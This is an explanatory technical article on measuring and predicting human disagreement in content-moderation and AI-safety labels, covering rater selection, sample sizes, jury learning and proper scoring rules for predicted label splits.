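If a disagreement is about values, people's beliefs should partly predict their votes. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more offensive (0.45). A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found links in the same directions.

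A correlation of −0.51 means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, which is a lot for one questionnaire. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants rating them 3.59. A team that records only demographics could therefore miss most of the pattern. Sang and Stanton, who studied 170 annotators, also linked hate speech labels to age and personality.

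Any two groups will differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between 100,000 random groupings of the same annotators. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower than agreement between the random groups, which would be unlikely if nationality made no difference.

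Differences between groups of annotators can come from knowledge as well as values. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some of them may have disapproved of the dialect, while others may have misread it. Sandri and colleagues list unfamiliar dialect under missing context for this reason. Explaining unfamiliar phrases to annotators and asking them to rate the text again would help separate disapproval from misreading. Finding no difference between groups is also weak evidence against a value disagreement, since people may divide over a value that the questionnaire didn't cover.

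### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

All of these tests cost annotators' time, so it would be convenient to read the cause from a model's output. Machine learning has a standard formula that seems to promise this. It takes several models and splits their total uncertainty about a post into two parts:

H[p̄(y|x)] = E_θ[H[p_θ(y|x)]] + I[Y; Θ | x]

Here x is the post, y is the label, p_θ is one model's set of probabilities, and p̄ is the average over all the models. H is entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit for a 50–50 choice. The first term on the right is the average of the models' entropies. Researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty and treat it as randomness that more data can't remove. The second term, mutual information, grows as the models differ more. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which better models or more data should reduce.

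If four models each give a post a 50% chance of being harassment, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If two models give 100% and two give 0%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

Suppose people divide evenly over the miner's post because of their values. Four models that predict the public's split will each return 50%, so the formula counts the disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. If the four models are instead told to judge as different kinds of moderator, two may return 0% and two 100%. The formula then counts the same disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, as if more data would settle it. The result depends on how the group of models is set up. Every model could also return 50% for the football post when it is shown without its thread, so the formula would count missing context as aleatoric uncertainty too.

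In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) make the related objection that the formula can't distinguish competing values from missing context or random variation, because it uses only the models' answers. They also cite research that found the two estimates strongly correlated, though the estimates are supposed to measure different things.

### Similar reasons, opposite conclusions

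Wawer and Chudziak tried to recover some of the missing information from models' written reasons. They prompted five agents, all running the same small language model (GPT-5.4-Nano), to take different moderators' perspectives: preventing harm, reading cultural context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression, or applying the law. Each agent wrote its reasons and decided whether to keep or remove each post.

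A separate program turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the explanations were across all ten pairs of agents. The researchers called the reasons similar if the average similarity was at least 0.72, and the conclusions the same if at least four of the five agents agreed. Combining these two classifications gives four states, which they tested on 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. They measured human disagreement as the spread of those ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

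| State | Reasons | Conclusions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | different | same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | opposed | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | opposed | 635 | 0.73 |

The signal built from these states had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement. Its AUROC for identifying the quarter of posts that divided annotators most was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for a supervised classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement and 0.66 for a measure of how evenly the five agents' votes split. The four-state method needs no training, but the researchers used another 200 posts with human ratings to choose the 0.72 threshold. The method also outperformed simpler measures with two other language models. This advantage disappeared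 when all five agents had the same prompt, so it depends on the different perspectives and not just on asking five times.

Wawer and Chudziak propose the method for choosing posts to escalate to human reviewers, and predicting disagreement may be enough for that purpose. They also offer an explanation, calling convergent disagreement "the signature of irreducible value pluralism". They reason that agents who describe a post alike but decide differently must be weighing values differently. Later in the paper, they accept that the method can't determine why people disagree.

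The table gives the explanation little support. When the agents reached opposed conclusions, average human disagreement was only slightly higher if their reasons were similar (0.81 against 0.73). It varied far more with whether the agents agreed, averaging about 0.74 when they didn't and 0.38 when they did. Similar reasons also went with more human disagreement when the agents agreed (0.59 against 0.34), even though there was then no conflict between them to explain. That comparison rests on only 41 posts, but it suggests that similar reasons may partly be a sign of a certain type of post, such as one that insults a group in familiar terms.

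One of their own examples shows the difficulty. The post complains that "these people" have "completely lost touch with reality" and are destroying what "we" built. The agents noticed much the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and law voted to keep it. Human disagreement was high, at 0.82. Annotators may well have been weighing protection from abuse against political speech. But nobody could tell who "these people" were, and annotators who pictured an ethnic minority would vote differently from those who pictured a government.

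The agents also disagree partly because of their instructions, since a prompt that stresses free expression makes a "keep" vote more likely. All five use the same model and share its gaps in knowledge, so a slur that the model doesn't recognise may get past all of them. The researchers point out that the agents' written reasons may be after-the-fact justifications. Giving human annotators more context for posts in both disagreement states would test the value explanation directly. If convergent disagreement marks value conflict, annotators with the added context should stay split more often on posts in that state than on posts in the other.

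### When equally accurate models contradict each other

Models can also produce different results for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. Training a classifier involves random choices, such as its starting values, so a different random seed can change how it classifies a particular post without changing its overall accuracy. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, retrained two toxicity classifiers many times, changing only the random seed, and kept the versions that were about equally accurate. The 35 versions of the first classifier gave conflicting results on 34% of test posts, and the 18 versions of the second did so on 24%. These percentages grow with the number of versions, because a post counts if even one version differs from the rest. Two versions picked at random disagreed on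 about 8% of posts for the first classifier and 7% for the second, which is closer to the chance that retraining once would change the result for an author's post.

Retrained versions of a classifier contradicted each other more often on posts that had also divided human annotators, so disagreement between versions overlaps with disagreement between people. But the versions also contradicted each other on posts where the annotators had been unanimous. If a team retrains a classifier 20 times and 12 versions return "toxic", the resulting 0.6 describes how much the verdict depends on chance in training, and all of the annotators may have called the same post harmless.

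## Choosing whose judgments to predict and collecting them

A reported split such as "40% would object" needs a named group of raters, which could be crowd workers on a labelling site, a platform's users, a community's moderators or the people a post targets. These groups can split very differently on the same text.

### One post, four splits

Suppose a player in a gaming forum writes to a woman, "Back to the kitchen, the grown-ups are raiding tonight." Four groups answer the question "Do you object to this post?" The numbers are invented.

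| Rater population | Share who object |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 40% |
| The forum's users | 34% |
| The forum's moderators | 60% |
| Women who use the forum | 70% |

If the forum hides any post that at least half of the raters object to, this one stays up when the raters are crowd workers or users, and is hidden when they are moderators or women. All of the raters understood the post. Among both crowd workers and users, 70% of the women and 25% of the men object, so the two groups' overall rates of objection differ only because a third of the crowd workers are women, compared with a fifth of the users.

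Whose judgments to collect depends on what the forum wants to know. The split among users predicts how the audience will react, while the split among moderators predicts whether a second moderator would agree with the first. If the forum is worried that women are leaving, it should ask women. Crowd workers are easy to recruit, but they are seldom the group whose judgments matter to the question.

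Real groups of annotators also judge content differently. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reviews research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. It also describes a study in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. A few datasets are designed to record such differences. In HS-Brexit, described in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled each tweet about Brexit.

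### How many people to ask

If *n* raters come at random from a population in which a share *p* would object, the share observed among them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This is the typical distance between the panel's share and the population's share. It is largest when the population divides evenly.

| Raters | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Average squared error at *p* = 0.5 |
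|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters, and adding raters reduces only the error due to chance. A hundred crowd workers would estimate the crowd's 40% with a standard error of about five points, but the estimate would still be about 30 points away from the figure for the women in the forum.

The same arithmetic limits how well any model can score. Let *q* be the model's prediction and *p̂* the share observed among *n* raters. The average squared difference between them is

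(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

The first term comes from the model's error and is zero if the model predicts the population's split perfectly. The second term, the sampling-noise floor, remains even then. If 40% of a population would object and a panel of five votes, the floor is 0.4 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.048, and a perfect prediction of 40% will match the panel's share only about 35% of the time.

With more than two labels, the floor on the squared error summed over all labels is (1 − Σ*p*ₖ²) / *n*, where *p*ₖ is the share of the population that would choose label *k*. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) estimates this floor at 0.069 for 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. The estimate uses each panel's observed shares in place of the unknown population shares.

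That estimate is probably too low. Small panels look more unanimous than the populations they come from, because an evenly divided population will often produce a 4–1 vote. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects for this on average and raises the floor to about 0.086. A team that uses the lower figure will overestimate how much its model can improve.

### Many comments or many raters

A team that can afford 1,000 labels could have 1,000 comments labelled once each, or 50 comments labelled by 20 people each. If it only wants an overall rate, such as how often readers find the site's comments toxic, it should label more comments. Suppose that on average 50% of readers find a comment toxic, and that this share varies between comments with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The overall rate then has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 comments and 4.4 points with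 50, because a smaller sample of comments is more likely to be unrepresentative. To show how readers divide over a particular comment, the team needs more than one label for it, and 20 labels give a usable estimate.

Comparing two models raises the same choice. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated such comparisons with artificial data resembling five real datasets, including the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Model A drew its answers from the same splits as the human raters, while model B drew from splits with some noise added. The researchers varied the number of items and raters to see when a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

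For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, but this nearly always required more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that teams should add items if they are measuring agreement with the majority and add raters if they are measuring the range of opinion. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that with a fixed budget, using as many as 100 raters per item can make comparisons more reproducible.

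In machine translation, by contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating documents once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. These results are compatible because a ranking of systems, like the overall toxicity rate, depends on an average across documents.

A team needs more raters because raters have consistent habits. Someone strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next, so a small panel's bias can carry over from comment to comment. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot conversations.

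A team can also divide its labeling budget between adjusting a model and testing it. Bisharat and colleagues found that they could adjust an existing model's probabilities about as well with one label per comment as with five, so single labels on many comments may be enough for that step. The team can then check the predicted splits against a smaller test set with 20 or more raters per comment.

### Recent datasets of AI safety judgments

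Two recent datasets keep each person's judgments about the safety of AI, but they assign raters to items differently. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had the same 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 chatbot prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were deliberately chosen to be mostly borderline. A hundred raters are enough to estimate the share of people who would rate a single prompt above a given point, with a standard error of at most 0.05.

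*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the DIVE dataset, for which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups, usually one person from each. DIVE can therefore show how young Black women differ from other raters across many images, but not how they would disagree among themselves about a single image. Raters received $22.50 each for a task that took 37 minutes on average, so payments to the main pool totalled about $14,000.

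Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. Raters could answer "unsure" if they lacked the cultural knowledge to judge the image. On the first question, a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen white rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. On the second, the probability was 0.53. Asking people to guess what others think therefore hides some of the difference between groups, so a team that wants to know how groups differ should ask for people's own reactions.

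Choosing raters by demographics has limits. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, a panel with the right mix of ages and ethnicities can be unrepresentative in other ways, such as in the attitudes that Sap and colleagues measured.

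Other researchers have kept individual answers to broader questions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such datasets, lists the Community Alignment Dataset, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers in five languages, along with each person's country, age, gender and education.

### One pooled split or a model of each person

The simplest way for a developer to use individual labels is to train one model on how all the annotators' votes split on each comment. This requires only the number of votes for each label, which many datasets keep. A model trained this way on labels from the gaming forum's users might correctly predict that 34% of them would object to the kitchen joke, but its answer wouldn't show that 70% of the women would.

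Davani and colleagues instead predicted each annotator's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, at least three per post. Their system used one language model for all the annotators and a separate output layer for each, trained only on that person's labels. For a new post, it predicts all 18 annotators' labels, which a developer can count to get a predicted split or use to compare particular people.

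Davani and colleagues reduced the 18 answers to a majority verdict, which matched the real majority slightly better than a standard classifier did. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the classifier. However, the method needs many labels from each annotator, and its split describes those 18 people, who may not resemble any population relevant to a platform.

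Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, described each annotator in words instead of giving each a separate output layer. Their model took a few sentences about the person, such as their age, race, politics and experience of toxic comments, followed by the comment, and predicted that person's rating on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a model given only the comment. A second model predicted which group the comment targeted, so that the system could predict how annotators from that group would rate it. The system's average error for the group's mean rating was 0.59, down from 0.76.

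They also tested how much a team needs to know about its annotators. Using three facts (race, social media use and whether the person considers toxic posts a problem) reduced the error to 0.79, the same as using a full set of demographic questions. This matters for privacy, because detailed answers about religion or sexual orientation could identify an annotator. The three facts helped mainly in combination, and none of those tested alone improved on the comment-only model by more than 0.01.

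### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who runs a classifier choose whose predicted judgments it follows. Their system used the data from Kumar and colleagues' survey, with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4, and worked as follows:

1. A moderator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men. A seat can also combine traits, such as a Black woman who is politically conservative.
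2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment. It combines a language model with the kind of software that recommends films, and learns from the comment, the annotator's groups and that annotator's own past ratings.
3. The system draws 100 different juries at random from annotators who fit the description.
4. It averages the twelve predicted ratings in each jury.
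5. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, so that a few unusual juries have little effect.

Past ratings were important to the prediction. In predicting individual ratings, a standard classifier had an average error of 0.90, a version that knew only the annotators' groups had 0.81, and the full system had 0.61. People in the same group therefore differ in ways their demographics don't capture. The error fell most for some of the people whom the standard classifier predicted worst. For Black annotators, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

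The moderator can also vary the jury's makeup by comment, for example by adding women when a post is about women. Another tool finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the gaming forum, an average of 47.5% of jurors would object on a jury of six women and six men, compared with just over 51% on a jury of seven women and five men. If the forum hides posts at 50%, replacing one man with a woman would cause the post to be hidden.

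The system also reports how many of the 100 juries reached each verdict, which is easy to mistake for the split in opinion among jurors. If 70% of the people in every eligible group would call a comment toxic, about 88% of twelve-person juries would have a majority for "toxic". With larger juries, that figure would be closer to 100% even if everyone's opinion stayed the same. A reported split should therefore give the expected share of jurors rather than the share of juries.

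In their user study, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to compose juries for an imaginary platform after seeing sample comments. They could analyse 16 of the juries. The proportion of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original dataset's annotators, and the proportion of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups targeted in the sample comments.

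On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But the standard classifier differed from the jury system in its model as well as in whose judgments it reflected, so some of the 13.6% may come from the change of model. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of annotators would show how much. The study also didn't test whether the members of any real community preferred the new verdicts.

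### Men's and women's judgments of irony

Two groups can give a label equally often and still disagree about which items it fits, so a team that compares only overall rates would miss the disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues looked for such disagreement in EPIC, a collection of 3,000 online posts with replies, which annotators had labelled as ironic or not. Men called 32.3% of the items ironic and women 30.4%, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of them.

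But chance could explain much of the 26%. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) reports that EPIC has a median of five labels per item, which leaves two or three from each gender. If three men and three women with identical views judged every item, and each vote had a 31% chance of being "ironic", the men and women would still reach opposite majorities about 35% of the time. If the chance were 10% for half the items and 52% for the other half, they would do so 28% of the time. Randomly reassigning the annotators to two groups and recounting the opposite majorities would show how much of the 26% is related to gender.

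Bisharat and colleagues then measured how well several models predicted each gender's split. The table gives the squared error summed over both labels, so lower is better.

| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| Same model with adjusted probabilities | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained to predict the split | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

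(The last gap comes from unrounded figures.) Predicting the split helped both groups, but the difference between the last two gaps was well within chance. We would expect this from a model that gives one answer per item. In the gaming forum, a pooled prediction of 34% is 9 points from the men's share and 36 points from the women's. A higher prediction would be closer to the women's share but further from the men's and from the share among all users.

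The gap doesn't prove that the models were worse at predicting women's judgments, because, as Bisharat and colleagues note, a group with fewer or more varied labels has a higher noise floor. If women and men are equally divided on an item with two labels from women and three from men, the floor is 50% higher for the women. EPIC is about irony, so it provides little evidence of how large such gaps would be for harassment.

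### When the majority outvotes the people harmed

The kitchen joke may be unacceptable even if 66% of the forum's users don't mind it. Women are a fifth of the users, so if all of them objected and no men did, the report would show only 20% objecting. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the group a statement targets should get special attention, because its members bear the harm and usually know most about it.

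Jury learning addresses part of this objection by making the weighting explicit. Any classifier trained on people's labels already gives some people more influence than others. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) calls the annotators behind an ordinary classifier an "implicit jury", and in Kumar and colleagues' data that jury was 74% white, a share the moderators who used the classifier had not chosen. If a forum announces that its jury has six women and six men, users can see and dispute that choice. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish their juries and let people try out alternatives.

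Stating the weights explicitly doesn't make them right. An operator could pick the jury that gives a convenient answer, and the tool that finds the deciding seat would make this easier. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that remain its own responsibility. The jurors' votes are only predictions based on labels that real people gave in the past, and nobody has asked those people about the new post. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to find cases where a community should be consulted, not to replace consulting it.

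Always deferring to the targeted group would not work either. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand, their model had identified exactly the right target groups for 58% of them. The target groups in their results include racists, who should presumably not decide how to judge posts that condemn racism. Some posts also set two vulnerable groups against each other. Members of the same group often disagree too, as when 30% of women didn't object to the kitchen joke.

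The forum could instead report that 34% of its users, and 70% of its female users, would object. Its policy team would still have to decide which number matters more for a rule about sexist jokes.

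## Scoring a prediction of human disagreement

Suppose a model predicts that 34% of the gaming forum's users would object to the kitchen joke, and eight of twenty users then object. The forum's team wants to know whether that was a good prediction and whether another model would have made a better one. The usual measures for classifiers can't show this, and some measures designed for disagreement give better scores to models that ignore small minorities.

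### Why the majority label is the wrong target

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's top answer matches the majority label. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a model that reports 51% and a model that reports 99% both count as right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does use the model's probabilities. An evaluator sorts items into bins by the probability of the model's top answer, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of those answers that were correct:

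ECE = Σ (share of items in bin *b*) × |accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Expected calibration error (ECE) works for rain forecasts, where it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance. It fails when "correct" means "matches the majority label". Suppose 100 comments would each divide the population 60 to 40 in favour of "toxic", and a model reports 60% for all of them. With enough annotators, the majority label is "toxic" every time, so accuracy is 100%, confidence is 60% and the ECE is 0.4. A model that reports 100% for every comment gets a perfect ECE of zero.

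In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. They scored an "oracle" that returned the annotators' observed split. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, an older language model trained on the task. When they made RoBERTa's probabilities less extreme, its ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the annotators' splits fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

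Ranking models by ECE can also put the wrong one first. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its full label distributions. The model trained on majority labels had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), although the other model's predictions were closer to the annotators' label distributions.

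Collecting more votes makes the problem worse. If the evaluator used one random vote per comment as the correct answer, 60% of those votes would be "toxic" and the accurate model would have almost no calibration error on a large test set. With the majority of five votes, 68% of the answers would be "toxic" and the model's calibration error would be 0.08. With the majority of 100 votes, the error would be about 0.38.

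In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) repairs the formula by replacing the accuracy in each bin with the average soft label. A model that reports 60% for comments with a toxic share of 60% then has an error of zero. But the repaired measure can't show whether a model distinguishes one comment from another. If half the comments have a toxic share of 10% and half have 90%, a model that reports 50% for all of them also has an error of zero.

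### The Brier and log scores

A proper scoring rule avoids both problems, because a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what it believes about each item. The two most common are the Brier score and the log score. Let *q* be the reported share for "toxic", and let *y* be 1 if a rater votes "toxic" and 0 otherwise. The losses are:

Brier: (*q* − *y*)²

Log: −ln *q* if *y* = 1, and −ln(1 − *q*) if *y* = 0

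If 60% of raters would call a comment toxic, a report of 0.6 has a Brier loss of 0.16 when the rater votes "toxic" and 0.36 when the rater doesn't. The average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The table compares this with other reports and adds the absolute error, |*q* − *y*|, with lower values being better on both measures.

| Reported share | Brier | Log | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
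| 0.6 (true) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

The Brier and log scores are both best for a prediction of 0.6. Absolute error is best for a prediction of 1.0, so it gives the best score to a model that predicts no disagreement. Squared error is smallest when a forecaster reports the mean of what might happen, and absolute error is smallest when it reports the median, as *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains. The mean of these votes is 0.6, but the median is 1. Using absolute error here is an easy mistake to make because it is the second most popular measure among academic forecasters, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009).

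Evaluators often use the soft label in place of the single vote *y*, which gives the soft Brier score. Adding raters lowers its sampling-noise floor but doesn't change which model has the smaller error, so on average the better model wins with one rater per item or with fifty. (Many researchers sum the squared differences over all labels, which doubles the score when there are two labels.)

The log score penalises extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a model reports that 0% of raters will recognise a coded slur and one rater does, the loss is infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by raising zeros to some small value, but that value then partly determines the ranking. The loss for that one vote is 4.6 if zeros are raised to 1%, and 6.9 if they are raised to 0.1%. The Brier score doesn't need this adjustment, but it hardly distinguishes a report of 1% from a report of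 0.1%.

An evaluator can also break the soft Brier score into parts to see why a model did badly. One part measures calibration, and another, resolution, measures how well the predictions separate items with different splits. Kohli tested label smoothing, which blends every majority label with the same amount of uncertainty. Compared with ordinary training on majority labels, smoothing cut calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution (0.160 to 0.161, where higher is better). Training on the real splits improved both, to 0.005 and 0.171. Most of the resolution must come from predicting the most popular label, since the model trained on majority labels already reached 0.160, although Kohli describes resolution as sorting items by ambiguity.

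### Distances between two splits

A Brier score of 0.02 means little to a policy team, and "off by 10 percentage points" is easier to understand. Distances give that kind of answer. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the reported and observed shares, and total variation is half of that:

Manhattan = Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|  Total variation = ½ Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Suppose annotators divide 60/30/10 over three labels and a model reports 50/30/20. The model put 10% of people under the wrong label, so total variation is 0.1 and the Manhattan distance is 0.2. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose "soft accuracy", the share of judgments the model placed correctly, which is one minus total variation, or 90% here. Of the measures they compared, their soft metric agreed best with people's preferences between predictions,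 though the agreement was modest.

These distances ignore the order of labels. Suppose a harassment scale has the levels none, mild, moderate and severe, and 60% of people choose moderate and 40% choose severe. One model predicts 100% moderate, and another predicts 60% moderate and 40% none. Total variation is 0.4 for both, although the second model wrongly predicts that 40% of people would see no harassment.

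The Wasserstein distance measures how far the misplaced people would have to move along the scale. The first model misplaced 40% of people by one step, for a distance of 0.4, and the second misplaced 40% by three steps, for a distance of 1.2. To compute the distance, an evaluator finds the difference between the predicted and actual shares of people at or below each level, then adds up the absolute differences. This treats every step as equally large, which is questionable if "severe" leads to a ban and "moderate" only to a warning.

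### How small panels hide minorities

All of these distances have a serious fault when an evaluator compares predictions with a small panel's votes. Suppose 10% of a population would object to a comment and five people vote. The chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the observed minority is usually zero, and a model can score better by predicting zero than by predicting the true 10%.

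| Reported minority | Average absolute distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 10% (true) | 0.118 | 0.018 |

The absolute distance gives a better score to the model that leaves the minority out. Adding more comments won't help, because the problem is too few votes per comment. With five raters, zero is the best report for any minority below about 13%. Larger minorities can be under-reported too. If 30% would object, the best report is 20%, the median share of objectors in samples of five raters. With 20 raters per comment, zero is the best report only for minorities below about 3%.

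The choice of scoring measure matters for content such as a coded slur that only its targets recognise. A team that picks its model by total variation on five votes could pick one that never predicts the targets' objection.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues proved in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) that the Wasserstein distance has the same fault. For any number of sampled votes, there is a divided population for which a unanimous report scores best. They recommend the Cramér distance, which forecasters call the ranked probability score. It is a proper scoring rule that squares the difference at each level before adding them up. For the two models on the harassment scale, it gives 0.16 and 0.48, so it still penalises the second model more for reporting "none".

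If the evaluator knows the whole population's split, the prediction that matches it gets the lowest total variation. With the 100 votes per item that Baan and colleagues use, the bias is small. But they are wrong to call total variation a proper scoring rule when an item has only the three to five votes that most datasets collect.

### LeWiDi-2025's change of metric

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a recurring competition in which teams predict how annotators will divide. Its earlier editions used cross-entropy, the log loss averaged over an item's votes. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that the third edition replaced cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had found counterintuitive properties in it and recommended Manhattan or Euclidean distance for two-label tasks.

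Average cross-entropy can be confusing because it depends on how much disagreement a dataset contains. A perfect prediction of an even split has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while a prediction of 80% on a unanimous item has only 0.22, so the perfect prediction looks worse. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction fixes this. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted split matches the human split.

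LeWiDi-2025 used Manhattan distance for irony and logical inference, and Wasserstein distance for sarcasm (rated from 1 to 6) and paraphrase (rated from −5 to 5). Leonardelli and colleagues judged the new measures intuitive and robust. They acknowledge that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so results can't be compared between datasets. They also say that ordered labels need more thought.

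The new measures are easier to read, but they have the problem described above. The irony data has about five annotators per item on average, and the sarcasm data has four to six. With four annotators, the best-scoring report leaves out any minority below 16%. The same happens at both ends of the sarcasm scale, so if few people would rate a reply 5 or 6, the best-scoring report gives those ratings zero probability. Competitors can exploit this without meaning to, as one team may have done by training on absolute error to match the metric.

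The paraphrase and inference data are a partial exception because the same four people labelled every item. If the aim is to predict those four people's votes, the votes are the whole population, so there is no sampling noise. But a model that is unsure how they will vote still does best by reporting the median of its guesses.

Euclidean distance wouldn't have helped, because with two labels it is the absolute difference multiplied by √2. Only the squared version, the soft Brier score, is proper. The organisers could have kept the distances for readability and ranked the teams by the soft Brier score or, for the ordered scales, the ranked probability score.

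A second task in LeWiDi-2025 asked teams to predict each annotator's label. The score was the share of wrong predictions for yes-or-no labels, and for scales it was the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. These scores suit a team that wants to predict how particular people will respond. But if each of 20 people has a 10% chance of objecting, the best prediction for each person is "no objection", and a team that counts those predictions will estimate that 0% object when it should expect 10%.

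### Knowing which items are disputed

A team with few reviewers, for example, may care less about exact shares than about which posts will divide people. Variance correlation measures how well a prediction identifies those posts. If a share *p* of people would choose a label, the variance of their votes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at an even split. The evaluator calculates this variance for every item, once from the observed share and once from the predicted share, and then correlates the two sets of values.

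Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use it together with distributional alignment, the average absolute difference between predicted and observed shares. They give an example with two items in which the measures rank two models differently:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average difference | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
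| Observed share | 0.33 | 0.40 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −1 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 | +1 |

Model A is closer on average but ranks the less disputed item as the more disputed one. Model B ranks the items correctly but is 18 points off on the first. (With only two items, the correlation is always −1 or +1 unless the variances tie.) A team choosing posts for review would prefer B, while a team telling users what share of people would object would prefer A.

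Variance correlation also doesn't measure which side is larger. A model that reports 20% when 80% of people object has the right variance, so it could have a perfect correlation while getting every majority wrong. Entropy correlation, a similar measure that Kohli and Kurniawan and colleagues use, has the same problem.

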